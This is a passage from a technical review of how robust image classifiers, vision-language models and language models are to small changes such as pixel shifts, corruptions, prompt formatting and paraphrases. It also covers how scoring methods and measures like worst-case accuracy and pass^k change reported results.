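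Here Δ is the largest permitted shift in pixels and *m* is the number of positions the crop can take along each side. A 140 by 140 pixel crop of a 224 by 224 pixel photo can take 85 positions along each side, so the guarantee for a one-pixel shift is (83 ÷ 87)², or 91%. The measured figures are higher because the network often gives the same output even when the crop changes.

The drawback is that the network receives only 39% of the photo's pixels. DINOv2 lost 1.7 points of accuracy, and ConvNext-L lost 4.5 with the same scoring rule. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method picks a full 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel photo. By their formula, however, the guarantee for a one-pixel shift would then fall to 78%, because the crop could take only 33 positions along each side. The guarantee also weakens as shifts grow, falling to 42% for nine pixels with the smaller crop, and it covers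 only shifts by whole pixels.

Another approach is to redesign the network to prevent aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) does this for a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes each as a unit. The ordinary version was 82.0% accurate, but only 70.9% in the worst case over cyclic shifts. The redesigned version scored 81.8% and 81.3%, and did almost as well on half-pixel shifts. An older method never changed its answer under whole-pixel shifts, but kept it in only 94.0% of cases when the shifts included half pixels. All these results are for cyclic shifts and may not hold for realistic ones. AFC is unaffected by cyclic shifts, but a realistic shift of one pixel still changes the match for one photo in ten.

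### Noise, fog and compression

For years, ImageNet-C was the standard test for changes in image quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from ImageNet's test photos by applying 15 types of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the work, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on any of the 75, so that the benchmark tests how a network copes with corruptions that are new to it.

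Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest. The test therefore compares each network with AlexNet, from 2012:

*corruption error = network's error rates summed over five severities ÷ AlexNet's error rates summed over the same five*

The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways, so small differences between scores in separate papers may mean little.

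A network can have a low corruption error simply because it is accurate on clean photos. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error rate from 40% to 70% and a newer network's from 25% to 55%. The newer network's corruption error is 55 ÷ 70, or 79%, even though fog added 30 points to both error rates. The relative corruption error subtracts the errors on clean photos first, so it is 30 ÷ 30, or 100%, the same as AlexNet's. On this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change from AlexNet to ResNet, a much more accurate design from 2015. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on foggy photos mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all photos.

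Training on web images has since changed what ImageNet-C measures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of 400 million web images and easily found photos with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression. Scores on ImageNet-C have also levelled off, so the test no longer separates the best models well. A high score may mean that a model copes with unfamiliar images, or only that it saw similar corruptions in training. This ambiguity matters little to someone whose images contain only ordinary fog and blur, but a lot to someone who needs a model to handle changes they can't predict.

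To test how models handle unexpected changes, Li, Klein and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photo from tiny pictures of similar colour. The 58 vision models they tested were much less accurate on these images, and accuracy varied far more from model to model. Nineteen people also classified the images after viewing each for 2.5 seconds, and the best models matched or beat the best people. In earlier tests of this kind, people had done better than models.

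### Models that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language model receives a picture and a question, and answers in words. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes such models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many examples. More recent measurements support this for changes in brightness and colour, but not for changes that move pixels.

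*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models from four families on 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three severities. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, a severe loss of brightness lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 points. Mild glass blur, which displaces pixels slightly as textured glass does, lowered it by 8.1 points, though a person would hardly notice the blur. Strong upsampling, which enlarges an image by computing new pixels from their neighbours, was among the worst changes, and the largest loss for any model was 34 points. Turning the picture upside down reduced accuracy by 10.3 points, but that figure may overstate the models' weakness, because the correct answer to a question about "above" or "below" can also change.

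Most of these models cut the picture into patches. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that displacing pixels disturbs these patches, while darkening the picture leaves them intact. Mild glass blur sometimes did more damage than strong glass blur, which is hard to explain by lost detail alone. The evidence on compression conflicts. The models Saxena and colleagues tested often coped well with it, but Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, report that JPEG compression and motion blur sharply reduced performance in all their models. Different models, tasks and compression levels could explain the disagreement.

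Small shifts also still change models' answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied eight cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to 560 images and asked two commercial models the same questions about them. GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifted copies, and at least one shift changed its answer on 19% of the images. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. If the changes were spread randomly across the copies, a rate of 8% per shift would affect about half the images after eight shifts, so the changes must be concentrated in a minority of images. Both models are now old, and the newest commercial systems may behave differently.

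Models also tend to be less accurate on images where a visual change flips their answer. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 79% of the time overall, but 88% on images where no visual change had altered its answer. That implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar flip rates in Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer open model. Shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 6.2% of its answers, and 16.8% of images had at least one changed answer. In one set of 27,944 shifted copies, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong ones became correct, so accuracy barely changed. The shifts moved the model's internal representation of an image by only about 4% of the typical distance between representations of unrelated images, so an answer can flip even when the representation changes little.

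### What scale has changed

Wani and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within three families. The table shows accuracy on the original images and the share of images for which the model's answer changed on at least one of 24 altered copies. The alterations include shifts, rotation, rescaling and text written over the image, so the rates in the last column are much higher than those for shifts alone. Sizes are in billions of weights.

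| Model | Size | Accuracy | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 53.0% | 67.1% |

In every family, the larger models were more accurate and less steady than the smallest. The steadiest model in the table is also the least accurate. One reason for this pattern may be that changing a picture has little effect on a model that makes little use of it. Saxena and colleagues found a clear case of this on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions. Removing the pictures lowered the models' scores there by only 12 points on average, compared with 47 on MMBench, and one small model did slightly better on damaged pictures than on clean ones.

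Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness consistently lags behind accuracy, but larger models were more robust in other comparisons. In the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, shifts affected 24% of images for the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL and 17% for the 7-billion-weight version. Among the classifiers that Shifman and Weiss tested, the large ConvNext kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift for 94.4% of photos, compared with 89.8% for the small one. Size alone therefore does not predict how steady a model will be, and design may matter more. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test of 84 CLIP-type models, the design of the part that processes the image strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

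Larger and more varied training sets have made noise, fog and poor lighting much less of a problem, but they have not done the same for small shifts and resizing. Software often resizes a picture before it reaches the model. Milder changes can also flip a model's answer, and researchers are still working on this. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026) describes a method meant to restore the original answer after a change in exposure, blur or JPEG compression. It adjusts the model's internal calculations when the model's margin is small, and it needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and known type of change.

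## Changes of wording and format in language models

A sentence can't change by a tiny amount the way a photo can. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and uses these lists to calculate how probable every possible next token is. Replacing "largest" with "biggest" swaps one list for another, and a typing error can replace a common token with several uncommon ones. A reader may hardly notice such a change, but it alters the model's numbers from the first layer on.

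A prompt is the text a model receives, such as "Which planet is largest? A. Mars B. Jupiter. Answer:". Researchers have mostly tested five kinds of variation on prompts like this one.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | "ANSWER:" instead of "Answer:" |
| Order of options or examples | "A. Jupiter B. Mars" |
| Paraphrase | "Which of these planets is the biggest?" |
| Typing error | "Which plnaet is largest?" |
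| Irrelevant sentence | "My sister owns a telescope." before the question |

When the options swap places, the correct answer is still Jupiter, but its letter changes from B to A. A test that compares letters would therefore count a model as inconsistent for choosing Jupiter both times.

The best-known early results come from models that are now old. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the prompt layout, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions. The paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, gave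 models school maths problems with an added sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

### One character between examples

Many tests show the model a few solved examples before the real question. The test writer has to choose a separator for the examples, usually a new line. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and question marks, without changing the examples or questions. The table shows the accuracy of five models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options each.

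| Model | Worst separator | Best separator | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (ampersand) | 52.0% (new line) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% (dollar sign) | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (question mark) | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (question mark) | 78.6% (at sign) | 45.6 |

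The paper's summary lists Qwen's spread as 23.5 points, but the full results include a lower score for the dollar sign, which makes the spread 25.0 points.

A spread depends only on the best and worst of the 30 results, so one odd character can produce most of it. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its score with the question mark is four standard deviations below that average and accounts for more than half of the variance. Gemma shows the same pattern on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scoring 65.0% with the question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 separators.

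The size of the effect also varies from test to test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points. On a task of sorting messages from bank customers into classes with meaningless names, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a new line separated the examples. The model can learn what each class means only from the examples, so it matters more that it can tell where each example ends.

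In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results for the three small models, Gemma leads when the separator is a new line and Qwen leads when it is an exclamation mark. Llama does not lead with any of the 30 separators, so these results don't fully support the paper's claim that the choice of separator can put any model in first place.

### What counts as a correct answer

These figures depend on how a program decides whether an answer is right. Log-likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests, compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The model does not write a reply. A model that would have written the correct answer as "The largest is Jupiter" may assign little probability to the bare letter "B", so this method can mark it wrong.

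Su and colleagues appear to have scored the open models this way. OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities they needed for GPT-4o, so they had the model write replies and used a program to search them for the answer. The standard search pattern did not extract the answers correctly, so they wrote one that looks for a letter from A to D at the start of the reply or after words such as "the correct answer is". If the question mark led GPT-4o to reply in another form, the program would have marked correct replies as wrong. Part of the range from 33.0% to 78.6% may therefore come from the search pattern.

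In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes from how the answers were scored. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the wording of the instructions and details such as whether letters or numbers labelled the options. They then compared the usual scoring with the judgments of a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and judged whether the reply and the correct answer meant the same thing.

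For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood scoring gave accuracies between 25% and 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Scoring with the judge gave an average accuracy of 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Another judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same result. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the ordinary scoring program recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and its results were about as steady as the judge's. Fixed rules can therefore work well if they accept every correct form of an answer.

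Hua and colleagues also had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. The table shows the results for the three multiple-choice sets. A rank correlation of 1 means the four open models rank in the same order under every template, and a correlation near 0 means the order under one template does little to predict the order under another. The last column covers Gemma-2 only.

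| Questions | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, judge | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ranking of the four models was far from stable even with the judge, and nearly half of Gemma-2's answers changed between right and wrong at least once. Over all six sets, 73% of questions had the same correctness under every template, which Hua and colleagues regard as minimal variation. For the other 27%, at least one of 12 ordinary templates changed whether the answer was right. That share would probably be higher with more templates, and it comes from only one model per set.

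Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a related fault in log-likelihood scoring. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both could learn the same facts. On easy science questions in each model's own language, the small English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3% under log-likelihood scoring. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. These similar written scores are weaker evidence of equal knowledge than they appear, because a strict matching rule that rejects two thirds of all answers could hide a difference.

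The researchers also replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability. This raised accuracy by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for the larger ones, but some gain is inevitable when only the correct option is tried in several wordings. Their proposed method scores every option on its most probable paraphrase, which reduced the gaps between the matched models by 14% to 96%, depending on the test.

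This criticism applies to the separator results too. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% in Su and colleagues' tests, but 83% in Hua and colleagues' tests when a judge read its replies. For Gemma-2-9B the figures were 61% and 90%. The prompts differed, but gaps that large suggest the scoring used by Su and colleagues missed many answers the models could have given. Hua and colleagues did not vary the separator, so it is unknown how much of the 18 to 29 points would remain if a judge read the replies. A company that uses a fixed program to read a model's output would still face the full effect, whatever its cause.

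### Which changes do the most damage

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of change on the same questions and included two commercial models. They asked each model to give the letter of its answer. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Word changes are typing errors, extra spaces, and words wrongly split or joined. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or new lines around the prompt. Added text includes emotional phrases and instructions to play a role.

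| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors and similar changes lowered every model's performance by about the same amount, regardless of size. Padding mostly hurt the performance of the open models. These losses are for the worst variant, so a typical typing error would do less harm. Romanou and colleagues also checked whether the changes had made questions unanswerable and found that 99.8% of the cases they sampled kept all the necessary information.

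Paraphrases did little harm to any model's performance except GPT-5's. However, GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may turn an awkward question into standard wording that is easier for other models to answer. Paraphrases by real users could lower performance more. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning, which the researchers limited to save computation.

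To measure how much wording matters overall, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model answering the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Suppose a model always gets six questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets two more right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Each of the two unsteady questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the average over all ten questions is 0.05. Wording accounts for 0.05 ÷ 0.21, or 24%, of the total. In the real tests, it accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. That share may include some chance variation, because the researchers ran each prompt only once.

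A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates this randomness from the effect of wording. Four models answered each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

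### Opinions and the order of options

Sensitivity also depends on the type of question. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with survey questions about politics and values, using open models from four families. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. This share averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions. Paraphrases made little difference to this gap, but layout changes widened it, with averages of 0.87 and 0.74. Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single reply to a survey question should not count as a model's stable opinion.

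Kamal and colleagues found that typing errors did less harm than layout changes, whereas Romanou and colleagues found word changes the most damaging for several models. Differences in method could explain this. Kamal and colleagues made small spelling mistakes and averaged the results over the variants, while Romanou and colleagues also split and joined words and reported the worst result.

The lowest average by far, 0.41, was for changes in the order of the options. This figure may be too low, because if the calculation compared letters after the options had moved, a model that kept choosing the same option would have looked inconsistent. *SecJev* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the text of the chosen options. It tested four sizes of a model built for security decisions, and reordering the options changed only 1.2% to 2.6% of answers. The model was specially trained for such choices,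 so the result may not carry over to general models, but it shows that a strong dependence on order is avoidable.

The paraphrase results in *SecJev* also vary by task. Overall, between 95% and 98% of answers stayed the same, depending on model size. But on a task about detecting manipulation, one version changed 23% of its answers, even though its accuracy moved by only one point.

### What happens inside the model

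Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, each describing part of the process. Su and colleagues looked at which words influence the answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of made-up dictionary entries and asked it to look one up. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on what separated the entries. The entry it needed had 25% more influence, relative to the other entries, when the separator was a new line rather than a space.

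Su and colleagues call this influence "attention", after the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on the others. But they measured it by removing tokens and recording the effect, so the measurement does not show which part of the network is responsible. They also did not increase the influence of the right entry to see whether accuracy recovered. Another of their experiments makes it more plausible that models lose track of where examples end. When the prompt named the separator, Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9% and its spread fell from 25.0 to 15.7 points. But the spread hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B.

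Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the first-order formula that describes small changes to images. They can't apply it to the text itself, because words don't change gradually, so they use the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer produces for the last token of the prompt. If two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states that differ by Δ*h*, then

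*change in the log probability of the correct answer ≈ g · Δh*

*size of that change ≤ length of g × length of Δh*

where *g* is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the hidden state. The second line gives an approximate upper limit, and the real change may be much smaller.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of Δ*h* grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image network, whose layers mostly bring pictures of the same class closer together, and conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the distances were measured on different scales. For the image network, they rescaled every list of numbers to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. The language model's lists cannot have been rescaled this way, since the distance reached about 70, and that distance could have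 grown simply because the numbers in later layers are larger.

Other parts of Liu and Chu's evidence are stronger. Within each family of models, those with a higher limit also tended to be more sensitive on an existing measure. Typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by layout changes and then paraphrases, which fits the damage that word changes did in the tests by Romanou and colleagues. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, sensitivity fell. This confirms that the difference between the states matters, though making them equal should bring the answers closer together anyway. They tested only models with 4 billion weights or fewer, which are far smaller than current commercial systems.

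Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. In the sentence "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone. The joint contribution of the pair is

*score with both words − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither*

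where a mask hides all the other words each time. If these scores were 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the joint contribution would be 2.3. Larger groups work the same way, and together the contributions add up exactly to the model's full score.

In one example, a question asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from the correct option to a wrong one. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so this combination went from supporting the right answer to counting slightly against it. Across 50 open models, the contributions of small groups of words changed least and those of large groups changed most.

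The method shows which combinations of words changed their effect, but not why a capital letter changed that effect. Most of the important contributions also changed sign, or changed considerably in size, when the answer stayed the same. Instability inside a model is therefore much more common than changed answers, although models with less of it answered more consistently.

Qin and colleagues found that larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same family. Su and colleagues state that size does not help, but their results are mixed. The 70-billion-weight Llama had a smaller spread than the 8-billion-weight one on MMLU (16.1 points against 18.3) and ARC-Challenge (2.6 against 5.8), but a larger spread on CommonsenseQA (40.0 against 29.1). In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the larger Llama lost about half as much accuracy on average as the smaller one, but the 8-billion-weight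 Qwen 3 lost more than the 4-billion-weight one. Size seems to help with many layout changes, but it does not guarantee an improvement on any particular one.

Qin and colleagues also found that solved examples make models steadier, and that even one helps considerably. This is compatible with the separator results, because an example can show the model what kind of answer to give but also adds a boundary the model has to recognise.

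### Results for newer models

Instructions may hardly matter on questions that a strong model nearly always gets right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with no special instructions, with instructions to act as an expert, and with a required answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 97.8% and 98.6%. None of the differences between instructions was statistically significant. But the wording of the questions did not vary, and a model that is right 98% of the time has few answers that are close to changing.

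Newer models can still fail badly with a particular prompt format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt containing solved examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. GPT-5.4's scores recovered with a simpler prompt, so the paper attributes the low scores to the format rather than a lack of ability. Comparing the three models with only the standard prompt would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4.

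*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that paraphrasing 262 questions about decisions did not reliably change the overall rate of one kind of choice across the four models tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the paraphrases, and two other models checked them. The paper notes that other rewordings might have an effect. The overall rate could also stay steady if answers to individual questions changed in opposite directions.

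Creative tasks give a model much more freedom. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent a creature from another planet and scores how unusual it is. Over six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Among four models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra ranked last with one wording and first with another. Some of this variation may be chance, since each model produced only ten creatures for each new wording. One wording also added the information that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, so a different answer to that wording is not necessarily a fault.

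## How a stable average hides unstable answers

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Someone then rewords every question without changing its meaning. Ten of the right answers become wrong, and ten of the wrong ones become right.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
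| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model's accuracy is 80% both times, but 20 of its 100 answers changed between right and wrong, and it was right both times on only 70 questions. Both accuracy figures come from the table's row and column totals, which many different tables could share. The change in accuracy reflects right answers gained minus right answers lost, so equal gains and losses cancel out. In Wani and colleagues' tests on shifted pictures, gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

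A model's accuracy limits how many of its answers can switch between right and wrong without changing the average. If a model scores 80% on 100 questions both before and after a change to the input, up to 40 answers may have switched, 20 in each direction. The maximum is four at 98% accuracy and all 100 at 50%.

Even the full table doesn't show flips from one wrong answer to another, because those questions stay in the "wrong both times" cell.

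### Four accuracy figures from one test

A test that words each question in several ways can produce four different accuracy figures. One is worst-case accuracy, calculated with those wordings as the stated set of variants.

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of adding more wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions right in the original wording | None |
| Mean accuracy | Share of wordings answered correctly, averaged over questions | Becomes a more precise estimate |
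| Worst-case accuracy | Questions right in every wording | Can only fall or stay the same |
| Any-variant accuracy | Questions right in at least one wording | Can only rise or stay the same |

Suppose that a model has a chance *p* of answering a particular question correctly in a randomly chosen wording, and that a tester draws *k* wordings independently. Then, averaging over the questions,

*mean accuracy = average of p*

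*worst-case accuracy = average of pᵏ*

*any-variant accuracy = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ*

Two invented models show how much *k* matters. Model A always gets 60 of the 100 questions right, and gets each of the other 40 right in half of all wordings. Model B always gets about 9 questions wrong, and gets each of the other 91 or so right in 87.5% of wordings. The table gives their expected results in percent.

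| Wordings tried | Mean, both models | A, every wording | B, every wording | A, at least one | B, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 80 | 61 | 47 | 99 | 91 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 24 | 100 | 91 |

With two wordings, both models match the opening example, so the test can't distinguish them. With ten, A is still right every time on 60 questions, but B is on only 24. So worst-case figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of wordings, and nobody can calculate the figure for ten wordings from the figure for two.

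### Thirteen models and their paraphrases

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculated all four figures for 13 language models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded those that shared too many words with the original, then those that failed either of two checks on meaning. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether both versions asked the same thing, and a different model tested whether each version implied the other. People who examined about 1,250 pairs agreed with the filter in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the question set.

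The models used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so that any change in an answer would come from the wording rather than from random sampling.

Mean accuracy over the paraphrases was mostly within five points of original accuracy, with a largest difference of 7.3 points, but individual answers changed much more. The researchers compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common result over the paraphrases. Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA closely matched the opening example. Its published percentages imply that it answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in their original wording. Over the paraphrases, it lost 22 of these and gained 22 others, so its accuracy stayed at 16.9%.

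Faghih and colleagues classed each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and report that 23% of this model's results changed from one class to another. By their percentages, that is 89 questions, but only 44 of them, about half, moved into or out of "correct". On the other 45, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer, which matters to a user but is not a change in correctness.

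For the maths problems, the comparison counted only whether each answer was right or wrong. The highest rate of change was also 23%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500, where 18 of 129 answers went from right to wrong and 12 went from wrong to right. Stronger models' answers changed less often. On TruthfulQA, 18 of GPT-4.1's 405 answers went from right to wrong and 13 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

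The most common result over a set of paraphrases is a kind of average, and it can hide disagreement within the set. Faghih and colleagues therefore also measured the share of sets in which a model's answers fell into at least two groups. That share reached 47.6%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K. The table shows their accuracy figures for TruthfulQA, in percent.

| Model | Original | Mean | Every wording | At least one |
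|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7 | 38.6 | 16.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 37.4 |

GPT-4.1 loses nearly 18 points when it must answer every wording of a question correctly, even though its mean accuracy is within three points of the original figure. Qwen-3 32B was more accurate and more consistent when it wrote out its reasoning first, but the two results cover different sets of questions, 275 with reasoning and 388 without. The researchers accepted a label only when at least three of four judge models agreed on it, which probably explains the missing questions. If judges disagree most about borderline answers, this rule may also have removed some of the least stable cases.

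Faghih and colleagues treat any-variant accuracy as a measure of knowledge that a model contains but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model giving a free-form answer is very unlikely to name the capital of France by luck. This argument is convincing for questions with thousands of possible answers, but much less so for questions with only two. A model that answered eight wordings of a yes-or-no question at random would be right at least once 99.6% of the time.

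Any-variant accuracy is also hard to turn into better answers, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording produced the right one. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write their own paraphrases of SimpleQA questions before answering, and six of them gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. On accuracy alone, it appears to have benefited more than GPT-4.1, which gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

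### Asking the same question again

Random sampling can also change a model's answer when the wording stays the same. Most measures of this come from tests of agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or changing a booking. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* do. They are the repeated-run counterparts of any-variant and worst-case accuracy.

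*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and gives these estimates for a task with *c* successes in *n* runs:

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

*pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Five runs form ten possible pairs. If an agent succeeds on four of the five runs, both runs succeed in six of those pairs, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. The formulas assume that the runs are interchangeable, which would be false if one run cancelled a flight and the next started with it already cancelled.

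Models often solve far more tasks at least once in several attempts than they solve every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell to between a half and a third when all three attempts had to succeed rather than one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times.

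The right measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. A programmer with good automated tests can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes, so pass@k describes the result well. Without such a check, a failed attempt may go into use. *BC-Bench* (2026), which covers programming for business software, reports the share of tasks solved on all five runs and leaves out pass@k because its intended users would not keep retrying.

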